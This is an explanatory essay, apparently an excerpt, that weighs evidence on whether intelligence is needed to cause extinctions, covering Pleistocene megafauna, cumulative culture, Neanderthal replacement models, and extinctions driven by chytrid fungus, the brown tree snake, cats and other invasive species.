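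Faith and others had already argued in 2018 that Africa's plant-eaters of a tonne or more began to decline too early for hominins to be the cause. *Disruption of trait-environment relationships in African megafauna occurred in the middle Pleistocene* describes the loss of these animals in eastern Africa as starting 4.6 million years ago and links it to the spread of grassland. If sabre-toothed cats depended on such prey, they might have died out with it. Faurby and colleagues reply that chemical traces in bones and the build of the cats' skeletons point to a diet of medium-sized animals, like that of other big carnivores.

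In a much larger study of the plant-eaters, *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse*, Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues (2026) modelled how often 396 species of African hoofed mammals, elephants and their relatives split into new species or died out over 23 million years. Extinction rates at the start of the Pleistocene were about three times as high as several million years earlier. The rise followed the drying of the continent, which the team tracked through dust in sea-floor cores. Without the drying, their model no longer predicted the overall loss of species.

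The number of very large species fell because they formed new species slowly, not because they died out faster than smaller animals. In the driest periods, animals under 45 kg had an extinction rate about 15% higher than those over a tonne, but they formed new species 2.2 times as fast. If early hunters who preferred big game had caused the decline, the largest animals would have died out faster than the rest.

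The model did not include carnivores or any measure of hominins, however, so it did not directly compare the effects of hominins and drought. Silvestro worked on both this study and the one on carnivores, and their findings can both be right. A drier climate could have thinned out the plant-eaters while hominins took food from the large carnivores that remained. Faurby and colleagues tested climate records from the fossil sites but not the dust record, which shows an abrupt rise 2.58 million years ago. Comparing that record with the carnivore extinctions would be a harder test of their hypothesis.

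Even if hominins did cause the carnivore extinctions, brain volume may not have been the reason. Their tools, diet, population size and ways of moving also changed during the same period, so a correlation with brain size cannot show which of these changes gave them their advantage.

### Large brains without a wave of extinctions

Brains reached their modern size long before most large mammals died out. Faurby and colleagues put hominin brains at around 1,500 cm³, at least as large as today's average, by the Middle Pleistocene, which ended about 129,000 years ago. Bergman and colleagues found that declines among the surviving large mammals became widespread on every landmass only between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago. The gap is at least 50,000 years and could be several times longer. Africa's sabre-toothed cats, by contrast, vanished too early for modern-sized brains to be the cause, since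 Svenning and colleagues place their loss in the Early Pleistocene.

Hominins had also left Africa without causing obvious upheaval. They were in Georgia by about 1.8 million years ago and in China and Spain soon after. Sun, de la Torre and Bibi (2026), in *No evidence that hominin dispersal across Eurasia was part of a wider turnover*, compared fossil communities of large mammals by body size, diet and way of moving. They found no significant change in Eurasia when hominins arrived. This is a coarse test, because one big cat species could disappear without altering the mix much. Sun and colleagues suspect that today's very uneven communities result from later extinctions.

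Islands offer another test of whether any hominin with a fairly large brain was bound to cause extinctions, because island animals are often few in number and have nowhere to retreat to. Hominins somehow crossed deep water to Flores, in Indonesia, where the oldest stone tools are about a million years old according to *A near-continuous archaeological record of Pleistocene human occupation at Leang Bulu Bettue*.

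In *No evidence for widespread island extinctions after Pleistocene hominin arrival* (2021), Louys, Braje and colleagues examined the records of every island where hominins are known to have lived during the Pleistocene. They found no general link between hominin arrival and extinctions, even though some of the hominins were *Homo sapiens*. Clear damage to island life appears only in the Holocene, the warm period of the past 11,700 years. They attribute the change to new technology, more travel, larger populations and different behaviour. If they are right, people with the same brains had very different effects on islands at different times.

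Some island extinctions did roughly coincide with the arrival of humans or earlier hominins. Live Science's *Hobbits and other early humans not 'destructive agents' of extinction, scientists find* reports that several animals disappeared from Flores soon after *Homo sapiens* came, including a giant stork, a vulture and a relative of the elephants, as did the small hominin *Homo floresiensis*. *The Biophysical Effects of Neolithic Island Colonization* describes a possible earlier case on Flores, where another elephant relative died out about 900,000 years ago, fairly close to the date of the first tools. It also reports that 88.9% of the mammals found only on Mediterranean islands vanished around the start of the Holocene, when hunter-gatherers were settling there.

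Many of the Pleistocene islands, including Britain, Borneo and Java, had at times been joined to a continent. Their animals were probably less vulnerable than moa, which had evolved on remote islands. In many cases, the records are also too poor to separate the effects of people from those of environmental change, so the lack of a link between people and extinctions doesn't prove that people did no harm. Still, the island evidence counts against the idea that a large brain alone made extinctions inevitable.

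The long delay on the continents has two other possible explanations. First, people could not wipe out the animals of Australia or America before they arrived there. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) places people with modern behaviour in Africa by 70,000 years ago, in Australia by 45,000 and on the shores of the Arctic Ocean by 30,000. This still leaves unexplained why people could suddenly live almost anywhere. Second, the brain's wiring may have changed while its size stayed the same, which skulls would reveal poorly if at all.

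### Why Franklin's men starved

Boyd and colleagues argue that people spread so widely because they learn from one another, and that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in even one difficult place. They describe what the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic needed to know to get through a winter.

Winter clothes had to be made from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and boots needed stitches fine enough to keep water out. A snow house needed a low entrance tunnel to hold in heat. Hunters caught seals at their breathing holes in the ice, where a bit of down over the opening moved when a seal came up. The only wood was driftwood, mostly spruce, so they made short bows and lashed sinew along the back to keep them from breaking.

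In 1845 the British explorer Sir John Franklin took two well-equipped ships into the Canadian Arctic with food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and the men tried to walk out. Boyd's *Culture*, a blog post for the Leakey Foundation, reports that 129 men died in an area where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903–1904. He learned from the local Netsilik people how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and his crew survived.

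The comparison shows how much local knowledge is worth, but it isn't a clean test of intelligence. Franklin's men were weak from scurvy and perhaps poisoned by lead from their tinned food. The Inuit also lived in small groups, and it is doubtful that seal hunting could have fed a party as large as Franklin's in one place. Still, general intelligence didn't save his men, even though they had about two years to learn.

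Cumulative culture can also produce good tools that nobody fully understands. An archer who copies the thickness, taper and sinew plaiting of a neighbour's better bow will get a bow that shoots further, even if only the plaiting matters. Boyd and colleagues describe a real case from West Greenland, where a hunter named Jens Reimer began trying in 1824 to steady his kayak so that he could shoot from it. He fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder, but it worked badly. Younger hunters made crude copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates turned out to work, and hunters improved them over the next 50 years.

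Experiments suggest that humans are unusually inclined to learn by copying. When an adult opens a puzzle box using some needless steps, children copy all of them. Chimpanzees mostly skip the needless steps and get the reward more efficiently. Copying every step makes sense when a learner can't tell which ones matter, as with food that is poisonous unless prepared in a particular way.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same broad set of tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantity and cause. They did much better at learning from others, communicating and working out what someone intended. This suggests that humans start with an advantage in social learning rather than in every kind of thinking, though a lead in physical reasoning may develop later. The experimenters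 were human, which probably made the social tasks easier for the children.

### When people lose their tools

Intelligence alone may not be enough for a group to reinvent a useful tool it has lost. Around the 1820s an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland killed many of the older people who knew how to make things, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Visitors in the 1850s and 1860s found the group without kayaks, bows or the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used to catch fish. The group couldn't hunt caribou and could hunt seals for only part of the year.

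They remembered these tools but could not recreate them. In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how, and they took up the tools at once. Boyd and colleagues report that the population, which had been falling, then began to grow. This is better evidence than Franklin's expedition because these people knew the Arctic, needed the tools and had some forty years to reinvent them.

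Tasmania is a larger and more disputed example. Boyd and colleagues cite it as a case in which a people's tools became simpler after rising seas cut the island off from Australia. Henrich had explained this in 2004 with a model of imperfect copying. Everyone tries to learn a craft from its best practitioner, and most end up worse at it, but a few do better through luck or talent. In a large group, the best learner is likely to surpass the teacher. The expected change in the best person's skill from one generation to the next is

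change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, and β is how widely learners differ. Skill rises when N is large and falls when it is small. Maintaining a craft takes about 83 learners if α is five times β, and nearly 1,700 if the craft is harder and α is eight times β. A shrinking or isolated population would therefore lose its most difficult crafts first, even if its members were as clever as before.

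Critics doubt that isolation made Tasmanians lose skills. Dwight Read argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on climate and the risk of going hungry than on population size, so Tasmanians may have dropped tools they no longer needed. Krist Vaesen and colleagues questioned both the assumption that everyone copies the best practitioner and the evidence that population size explains changes in ancient toolkits. The model shows that isolation could destroy skills. Whether it did in Tasmania depends on whether the lost tools would still have been useful, which is much harder to establish than in Greenland.

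### Does culture depend on intelligence?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that individual intelligence mattered most. In passages that Boyd and colleagues quote from his 2010 paper, he says that people reason about cause and effect, which lets them invent traps, weapons and poisons suited to wherever they live. Others who hold this view, including Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, accept that social learning matters because it lets people use a discovery without having to make it themselves. Supporters of this view call the human way of life the "cognitive niche", whereas Boyd and colleagues prefer "cultural niche".

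Somebody must invent things before others can copy them, which supports Pinker's side. Chimpanzees learn some habits from each other but have not built up anything like an Inuit toolkit. Large brains may therefore be necessary for cumulative culture even if they aren't enough to produce it.

Boyd and colleagues reply that saving people the effort of discovery would not, on its own, make a population any better adapted. Suppose a good technique is worth 10, and the effort of working it out alone takes away 2, so an independent learner gains 8. Imitators avoid that effort, so they gain more than 8 on average as long as what they copy is right more than 80% of the time. They therefore become more common. But as they do, more of them copy other imitators, whose methods may no longer suit the conditions. Once copied methods are right only 80% of the time, the advantage disappears and everybody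 gains 8 on average, the same as if nobody had imitated.

Culture raises that average only if it also improves the supply of good techniques. It can do so when people copy selectively, choosing the most successful person or working things out for themselves when that is easy, and when each generation starts from the last one's improvements. Selective copying takes some judgement, so individual intelligence still has a role in this argument, though a limited one. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, which favours the cultural explanation, gives individual learning and creativity a key role. It argues that many people of modest ability, improving things over generations, can outdo any single genius.

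A modelling study, *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, suggests why the dependence runs both ways. In the model, social learning reliably takes hold only between two extremes. Individuals who learn very little for themselves behave too unreliably to be worth copying, while those who can easily learn everything they need have little reason to copy others. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, instead put social life first, arguing that hunter-gatherers' habit of moving between camps and cooperating with unrelated people created the conditions in which teaching and accurate copying could evolve.

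Culture's clearest advantage over larger brains is speed. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich point out in *The cultural evolution of technology* that, until recently, human tools were not obviously more complex than some things animals build without culture. But people can develop a new tool far faster than natural selection can produce a new instinct. This matters to large animals that breed slowly, because their defences also evolve slowly.

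### What would separate the two accounts?

One useful kind of evidence is whether people understand why their methods work. If individuals invent methods by reasoning about causes and then share what they learn, users should often be able to give the right reason, whereas many will have no idea if methods improve mainly through copying and selection. Boyd and colleagues cite Fijian women, who avoid certain sea creatures during pregnancy and so reduce their risk of poisoning. The women share these food taboos but explain them in different ways. This supports the cultural account for food taboos, though people may understand other methods, such as trapping animals, much better.

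If ancient DNA showed that a genetic change affecting reasoning had spread shortly before people left Africa, the cognitive account would explain the timing well, even though brains stayed the same size. Neanderthals are another possible comparison, since their brains were as large as ours. But a difference in culture between two species could reflect a difference in how their brains worked, so comparisons within our own species are easier to interpret.

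If accumulated culture gave humans this power, people of the same species should affect animals differently when they gain or lose tools. Killing a large animal that has never learned to fear people may take fairly little inherited knowledge, while sewing warm clothes or crossing an ocean to reach it takes a great deal. Culture may therefore have mattered most by bringing people to new animals and letting them stay. It could also matter for the hunting itself, since the Polar Inuit stopped hunting caribou when they lost their bows. A record of caribou numbers in north-west Greenland before the epidemic, during the forty years without bows and after 1862 would allow a small but direct test of the prediction.

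## Why did the Neanderthals disappear?

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for almost 400,000 years, then died out within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. Of the well-known species that people may have driven out, Neanderthals were the most like us. They had brains as large as ours, made complex tools and had children with modern humans. Either modern humans had an advantage that brain size doesn't reflect, or one species can replace another without being cleverer.

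### When the two species met

Neanderthals had disappeared from most of Europe by about 40,000 years ago. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of their overlap with modern humans in that region to about 47,000 years ago. In southern Iberia, which modern humans reached late, Neanderthals may have survived until about 36,000 years ago, according to *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution*.

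These dates are close to the limit of radiocarbon dating, where a little modern contamination makes a bone look thousands of years too young. Neanderthals and modern humans in the same part of Europe also didn't necessarily live side by side. Dates from bone tools suggest that modern humans reached Belgium only after its Neanderthals had gone.

The two species had met much earlier in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, report modern human remains there from 120,000 years ago and signs of interbreeding from about 100,000 years ago. Neanderthals survived for about 60,000 years after that first contact, so large-brained modern humans didn't always replace them quickly.

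### Were Neanderthals less intelligent?

The archaeological case for a cognitive difference rests mainly on changes in Europe during and after the replacement. Population densities rose two- to tenfold in many places, art became much more common, and people made more varied and complex tools.

Kolodny and Feldman doubt that superior minds explain these changes. In the Levant, Neanderthals and modern humans made tools that look the same before the replacement. The full set of new tools and art appeared in Siberia, East Asia and Australia only 10,000 to 20,000 years later. They suggest that moving into new territory and meeting another species may have prompted these inventions, which would make them a result of the replacement rather than its cause.

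Genetic evidence is more direct but has not settled the question. In nearly all living people, the protein made by the gene TKTL1 differs from the Neanderthal version by one amino acid. Pinson and colleagues compared the two versions in animals, brain tissue and organoids (small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells). The modern version led to many more neurons, and they suggested it had helped enlarge the frontal lobe.

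A published comment pointed out that some living people carry the Neanderthal version. Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, found 62 carriers among roughly 455,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Only five unrelated carriers had usable brain scans. Their frontal lobes mostly fell within the middle half of the range for 2,145 similar people without the variant. The gene is on the X chromosome, of which men have only one copy, so men with the Neanderthal version have no other version of the gene. The comparison of qualifications included nine such men, and four of them had a degree.

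Five scans can't rule out a small effect, and a degree is a poor measure of how well someone thinks. But the laboratory work implied a large effect, and the carriers show no sign of one. The method also tests only one gene at a time, while modern humans differ from Neanderthals in dozens of proteins and nobody alive has the whole Neanderthal set. *Longer metaphase and fewer chromosome segregation errors* reports that the two also differ in how accurately their developing brain cells share out chromosomes when they divide. Nobody knows whether this affected how adult Neanderthals thought.

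### Competition with a small advantage

Two groups that live on the same food compete even if they never fight. Ecologists expect the group that uses the food slightly better to replace the other, a process they call competitive exclusion. Suppose a valley can feed either 100 Neanderthals or 105 modern humans. When it is full of Neanderthals, a few modern humans can find enough food to multiply. Once there are 105 modern humans, Neanderthals can no longer replace their losses, so they eventually die out even though the modern humans' advantage is only 5%.

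In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (2008), Banks, d'Errico and colleagues combined dated sites with climate simulations and found that Neanderthals and modern humans used similar environments, as competitive exclusion requires.

In 2016, Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki added culture to a competition model, in which better culture supports a larger population, which in turn sustains better culture. A small group of newcomers can then displace a larger resident population if its cultural lead is big enough, even when both species learn equally well. Such a lead could come from history, as it did for the Inuit who brought kayaks and bows back to north-west Greenland.

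### Replacement without any advantage

Feldman then worked with Kolodny on a model in which neither species has any advantage. It divides Europe and the Levant into a fixed number of territories, each held by one band, and at the start every band is Neanderthal. At each step, one randomly chosen band dies out and a copy of another randomly chosen band replaces it. Occasionally a modern human band arrives from Africa and has the same chance as any other band of taking over the empty territory.

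If *i* of the *N* bands are modern and no migrant arrives, the chances at each step are:

one more modern band: (N − i)/N × i/(N − 1)

one fewer modern band: i/N × (N − i)/(N − 1)

The number of modern bands rises when a Neanderthal band dies out and a modern one replaces it, and falls when the reverse happens. The two changes are equally likely, so the number drifts up and down at random until one species has every territory.

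A modern human band that takes one of 100 territories has a 1% chance that its descendants will eventually hold them all. Its line usually dies out, but more bands keep coming from Africa, while Neanderthals have no outside population to replenish them. Modern humans therefore need only one band's line to succeed. If each band that gains a territory counts as a separate attempt, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is 0.99^k, which is 37% after 100 attempts, 5% after 300 and less than 1% after 500.

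Replacement is therefore certain in this model, but it might not happen fast enough to fit the record. To test this, Kolodny and Feldman ran 500 simulations for each number of territories and compared the results with a 12,000-year overlap between Neanderthals and modern humans across Europe and the Levant. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, replacement would be too slow only if each territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years, which seems unlikely.

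The model is harder to defend if the Neanderthal population was large, because drift would then have taken longer. Estimates go up to 70,000, which would mean 1,400 bands of 50, but the simulations stopped at 500 bands. If the necessary turnover rises in proportion to the number of bands, each territory would have had to change hands about every 36 years. Kolodny and Feldman deal with the highest estimate by assuming groups of 1,000, but a group that large seems much less likely to die out all at once.

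Kolodny and Feldman also let bands migrate both ways between Africa and Europe. Modern humans still usually won, because Africa had more people. With ten times as many bands in Africa as in Europe, and equal numbers of migrants in each direction, Neanderthals won only about one time in ten. Africa's larger population could have come from its climate and land area, but better tools could also have contributed. So the model shows that modern humans didn't need an advantage within Europe to replace the Neanderthals, but it can't rule out that ability contributed to their numbers.

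### Small populations and bad luck

In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient* (2019), Krist Vaesen and colleagues left competition out of their model. They included the risks that small populations usually face, such as inbreeding, chance and Allee effects like difficulty finding mates. They concluded that these risks could have been enough to wipe out the Neanderthals, even if Neanderthals were as capable as modern humans.

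Small populations alone may not explain the disappearance, because Neanderthals had lived in them for hundreds of thousands of years. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that the arrival of modern humans changed where Neanderthal groups lived, which worsened the problems their small populations already faced. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* describes a similar problem. Neanderthal numbers fell while the area of suitable land held steady or grew, possibly because scattered groups could no longer reach the better land or one another.

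Neanderthals could have died out because of a slight drop in survival. In the population model in *Living on the edge*, a drop of less than 1.5% in the survival of the youngest children leads to extinction in under 2,000 years, and a drop of 0.4% does so in 10,000 years. If a new disease had cut infant survival by 10%, Neanderthals would have vanished much faster than the archaeological record suggests. Hunger, isolation and competition could each have caused the smaller drops, so the model doesn't identify the cause.

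### Comparing the causes in one model

In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated Neanderthals and modern humans spreading across a map with changing climate and vegetation. The simulation included competition, interbreeding and abrupt climate change, and he could switch each one on or off. Abrupt climate change mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but could not account for the whole extinction, and interbreeding contributed little. The simulation reproduced the extinction realistically only when modern humans were considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food.

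The claim that Neanderthals would have died out only if modern humans had an advantage applies to Timmermann's model, which assumes that the two species competed for the same food. Kolodny and Feldman's model produces replacement without one, because it gives chance and repeated migration a larger role. Even if Timmermann is right about the advantage, it need not have been mental. Archaeology Magazine's *Computer Model Simulates Neanderthal Extinction Scenarios* (2020) reports that he suggested better hunting techniques, stronger immune systems or higher birth rates.

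Timmermann also points out that Neanderthals survived in Eurasia for 300,000 years and then vanished at about the time modern humans arrived. The timing is good evidence that the newcomers mattered, but it doesn't favour competition over the other explanations, since their arrival could equally have started the random replacement or broken up the Neanderthal population.

### What the new genomes add

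Genetic findings from 2026 make a slow decline through inbreeding less likely. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* had suggested such a decline based on bone abnormalities in a Neanderthal family, and genomes from the Altai Mountains in Siberia show mating between close relatives. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied 27 late Neanderthals from Belgium and France and obtained one detailed genome, from a woman or girl found at Goyet in Belgium.

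A child of close relatives inherits long stretches of identical DNA from both parents, but the Goyet genome has no excess of these. The team also found no significant increase in harmful mutations between earlier and later Neanderthals, although with so few genomes to compare, they could have missed a modest one. Bossoms Mesa told ScienceAlert that the results don't rule out a population vulnerable for other reasons.

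Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, used mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, to trace the population history of late Neanderthals. Nearly all those in their sample belonged to one maternal lineage, which began to diversify about 65,000 years ago, probably in south-western France. Effective population size then fell sharply between about 44,500 and 42,000 years ago. Cosimo Posth, the senior researcher, told Live Science that low genetic diversity might have made Neanderthals less able to survive climate change and other disruptions.

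Both findings could be right, because genetic diversity falls much more slowly than population size. A population with an effective size of 1,000 loses only about 5% of its diversity in 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years. The Goyet individual may also have lived before most of the decline. Bossoms Mesa's team dates her to about 45,000 years ago, although a previous radiocarbon date places her at 43,000 to 42,000. The decline is uncertain, since the estimate relies on a small part of the genome from a few dozen individuals. If the dates are right, the decline began after modern humans had reached north-western Europe, as expected if they caused it.

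### Does absorption count as extinction?

Neanderthals may have disappeared partly because they interbred with modern humans. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* describes small groups from a much larger modern human population repeatedly joining Neanderthal communities. If each group supplied 5% of the next generation's genes, the Neanderthal share would fall to 0.95^n after *n* arrivals. After 60 arrivals it would be less than 5%, even if no Neanderthal died early or went childless.

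If this account is right, some late Neanderthals should have had recent modern human ancestors. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues report that none of the 16 Neanderthals from the past 50,000 years with suitable DNA had such ancestors. All 13 modern humans from Eurasia who lived more than 40,000 years ago and whose genomes have been sequenced had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor four to ten generations back. Mixed children may have grown up mainly in modern human groups, or their descendants in Neanderthal groups may have died out. Sixteen individuals are also too few to rule out mixed communities elsewhere.

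Many Neanderthals could have been absorbed into modern human populations even though people outside Africa have only about 2% Neanderthal DNA today. If 2,000 Neanderthals had joined 98,000 modern humans and everyone had left the same number of descendants, the combined population would have had 2% Neanderthal ancestry. But the Neanderthal DNA in living people is closer to that of a Neanderthal from Croatia than to that of one from Goyet, in Belgium. Absorption therefore seems a poor explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance from Belgium and France.

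Absorption counts as extinction in the ordinary sense, because no separate Neanderthal population survives, but it differs from dying out through starvation or killing. A Neanderthal woman who joined a modern human band and raised children there helped to end her species, but she could have living descendants today.

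## Can species with little or no intelligence drive others extinct?

Modern humans may have replaced Neanderthals without being more intelligent, but both species had large brains. Organisms with small brains or none give a clearer test of whether a species needs intelligence to drive another extinct.

### A fungus with many hosts

Chytridiomycosis is a skin disease of amphibians caused by two related fungi, one of which, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, accounts for nearly all the recorded damage. Its spores swim through water and grow in a frog's skin. Frogs absorb water and salts through their skin, so a heavy infection upsets the balance of salts in the blood until the heart stops. The fungus has no nervous system, so it can't learn or plan.

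Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, linked the fungal disease to declines in at least 501 species, or 6.5% of all known amphibians. They classed 90 of these as confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. The mountain chicken, a large Caribbean frog, lost over 85% of its population on Dominica in less than 18 months, according to *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction*.

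A disease that infects only one species often fades as its victims become scarce. If each sick frog infects two others in a crowded pond, it will infect only about one when half the frogs have died, and the outbreak will then die down. The chytrid fungus can keep spreading even when one host becomes scarce, because it infects many species and persists in the environment. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that 1,375 of the 2,525 amphibian species sampled included at least one infected animal. Some hosts carry the fungus without dying, so a common species that tolerates it can keep infecting a rare one that doesn't.

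The figure of 501 is disputed. Lambert and Womack (2020) tried to reproduce the ratings Scheele's team gave the evidence for each species. More than half the ratings changed, and many fell from several lines of evidence to expert opinion alone. An earlier audit, *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, found confirmed disease in only 15% of the 421 species the Red List described as threatened by it.

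Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020) replied in *Response to Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic”* that Lambert and Womack had relied on four columns of a data table, but the ratings drew on 454 references and on specialists' knowledge of the animals. Many frogs also disappeared before anyone had discovered the fungus, so papers written at the time suggest other causes. For example, a 1989 study noted that Australia's corroboree frogs had declined during a drought, and later research showed that the disease was involved.

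Expert judgement is hard to avoid when species vanished before anyone could test them, but readers should be able to see where it was used. The total could be far from correct, but a few good cases are enough to show that a fungus can wipe out a species. Lambert and Womack themselves accept that the disease has done severe harm, and some of the mass deaths happened in places that people had barely disturbed. In 2006, Lisa Schloegel and colleagues described Australia's sharp-snouted day frog as possibly the first documented case of an infection wiping out a wild species.

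### Predators with other food

The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam by accident around 1950. Guam's birds had evolved without a predator that climbs trees at night and had no defence against it. By 1990, according to *The role of introduced species in the degradation of island ecosystems* (1998), most of the island's forest had only three native vertebrate species left, all small lizards.

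Several observations point to the snake as the cause. *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* reports that the birds' ranges shrank as the snake's range grew. When researchers set out traps baited with live birds, snakes took many of the birds where wild populations had declined, and few or none where wild populations were stable.

Most of these losses were local disappearances rather than extinctions. The US Geological Survey's *Extinctions and Loss of Species from Guam* lists nine of 11 native forest birds as gone from the island. Five of the nine were species or subspecies that lived nowhere else. The Guam flycatcher is extinct, but the Guam rail survived because people bred it in captivity.

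The snakes also ate lizards, so they did not starve when birds became rare. According to a National Academies chapter, many young snakes in the species' native range seem to die for lack of prey small enough to swallow. Guam had plenty of small lizards, both native and introduced. *The disappearance of Guam's wildlife* (1997) describes the snakes there as extraordinarily abundant, although the species lays small clutches and its breeding is otherwise unremarkable.

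Some simple arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows why the other food matters so much. Suppose each snake catches 1% of an island's birds every year, and the birds would increase by 30% a year if nothing hunted them. With *P* snakes, the number of birds a year later is

birds × 1.3 × 0.99^P

The birds decline whenever there are 27 or more snakes, however many birds are left. With 50 snakes, a population of 2,000 birds falls to fewer than ten in 23 years. If each snake needed 20 meals a year and ate only birds, the snakes would begin to starve once there were fewer than about 2,000 birds, and the remaining birds might recover. But if lizards supply those meals, there will still be 50 snakes when the last bird dies.

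The snakes also kill birds too big for them to swallow. Researchers put radio transmitters on about 400 fledglings of the Såli, a local starling. Virginia Tech (2024) reports that almost exactly half of the birds killed by snakes were never eaten. The team found them on the ground with saliva on their heads and necks from snakes' failed attempts to swallow them. Snakes that judged size better would have killed fewer birds, so their poor judgement added to the damage.

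An even simpler hunter, the rosy wolfsnail of the south-eastern United States, wiped out many of the tree snails of the Pacific islands. Officials released it in Hawaii in the 1950s and in French Polynesia in the 1970s to control giant African snails, which were eating crops. The wolfsnail hunts other snails by following their slime trails. The native *Partula* tree snails were easy prey, and they bear only one live young at a time. By 1987, ten years after the wolfsnail's release on Moorea, biologists could find no wild *Partula* there, although a few survivors turned up later. The wolfsnail could survive without them because it also eats other snails and slugs, including young African snails.

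### Cats and rodents

Cats and rats learn far better than snails but are still far less able than humans. *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (Doherty, Glen and colleagues, 2016) linked 30 species of introduced mammal to 58% of all recent extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles. These were 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, according to the researchers' article in The Conversation, *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction*. Most of the extinct species lived on islands, and many had never met a predatory mammal.

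| Introduced species | Species harmed | Extinct, confirmed or presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Chytrid fungi | 501 | 90 |
| Cats | 430 | 63 |
| Five species of rodent | 420 | 75 |

These counts are only roughly comparable. The figure for the fungi includes every species in decline, while the others include only species that are threatened or extinct. Cats and rats often invade the same island, so some of the species they harm are counted in both rows. Still, the damage in the table does not appear to rise with intelligence. Two primate species are also among the 30 harmful mammals, but neither is among the most harmful. That is weak evidence by itself, since people have taken cats and rats to many more places than monkeys.

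Cats can survive the loss of almost any one prey species because they eat so many others. *A global synthesis and assessment of free-ranging domestic cat diet* lists 2,084 species that they eat. In Australia, cats and foxes can live on introduced rabbits while they hunt rarer native mammals to extinction. When biological control reduced the number of rabbits in southern Australia, cats and foxes declined too, and several vulnerable native mammals spread into new areas. Woinarski, Legge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, cite this as evidence that the predators had been limiting the native mammals. These changes also support the idea that predators remain a threat to rare prey when they have other food.

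Their paper replies to Wallach and Lundgren (2025), who argue in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* that researchers have blamed these predators with little proof. Official lists link 64 threatened Australian mammals to cats, but Wallach and Lundgren found a supporting study with data on both predator and prey populations for only 13 of them. Across the studies they could combine, threatened mammals were no scarcer where or when cats were more common. They also say that many local populations may have vanished before foxes arrived, and some before cats did.

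Woinarski and colleagues object that the last record of an animal in remote country does not reliably show when it died out. In their reanalysis of the same data, people last recorded the lost mammals an average of 41 years after cats reached an area. For foxes the average was four years, but this figure is too uncertain to show that the mammals survived past the foxes' arrival. The researchers add that predators and prey both increase in deserts after rain, which can hide the harm predators do to prey.

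Cats and foxes probably caused many of the Australian losses, though the evidence for particular species is often thin. An animal that disappears 41 years after cats arrive could have died out for another reason, such as grazing by livestock. The better evidence comes from places where people have removed or fenced out the predators. Woinarski and colleagues report that vulnerable mammals usually establish themselves when released there, and fail where cats and foxes remain. Some species also survived on islands without these predators after vanishing from the mainland.

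### Were people the real cause?

One objection is that human intelligence played a part in each of these extinctions, because people brought the species responsible to their victims. People carried cats around the world by ship, released the wolfsnail on purpose and took the snake to Guam by mistake. Scheele and colleagues think people also helped spread the chytrid fungus from Asia.

The objection is right about how the species met. Oceans had kept many of them apart for millions of years, and crossing an ocean regularly takes ships, navigation and accumulated knowledge. Human transport explains why so many of these extinctions happened within a few centuries. In *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) count 236 extinctions since 1500 among vertebrates that lived only on islands and 72 among all other land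 vertebrates, though the second group has more than three times as many species. They find that invasive species were the main threat to the island birds, mammals and reptiles that died out.

It took human skill to bring the snake to Guam by ship, but the snake needed no human help to kill the birds there. The birds would have been no safer if a few snakes had arrived on a floating tree instead. Animals occasionally cross the sea this way, and many lizards reached remote islands by doing so.

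Cyanobacteria may have done enormous harm to other microbes. These single-celled organisms use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the air, which had previously contained almost none. Oxygen damages cells that have no chemical defences against it, so it would have poisoned many microbes. The cyanobacteria did not feed on these microbes, so they would have gone on releasing oxygen however few of them survived.

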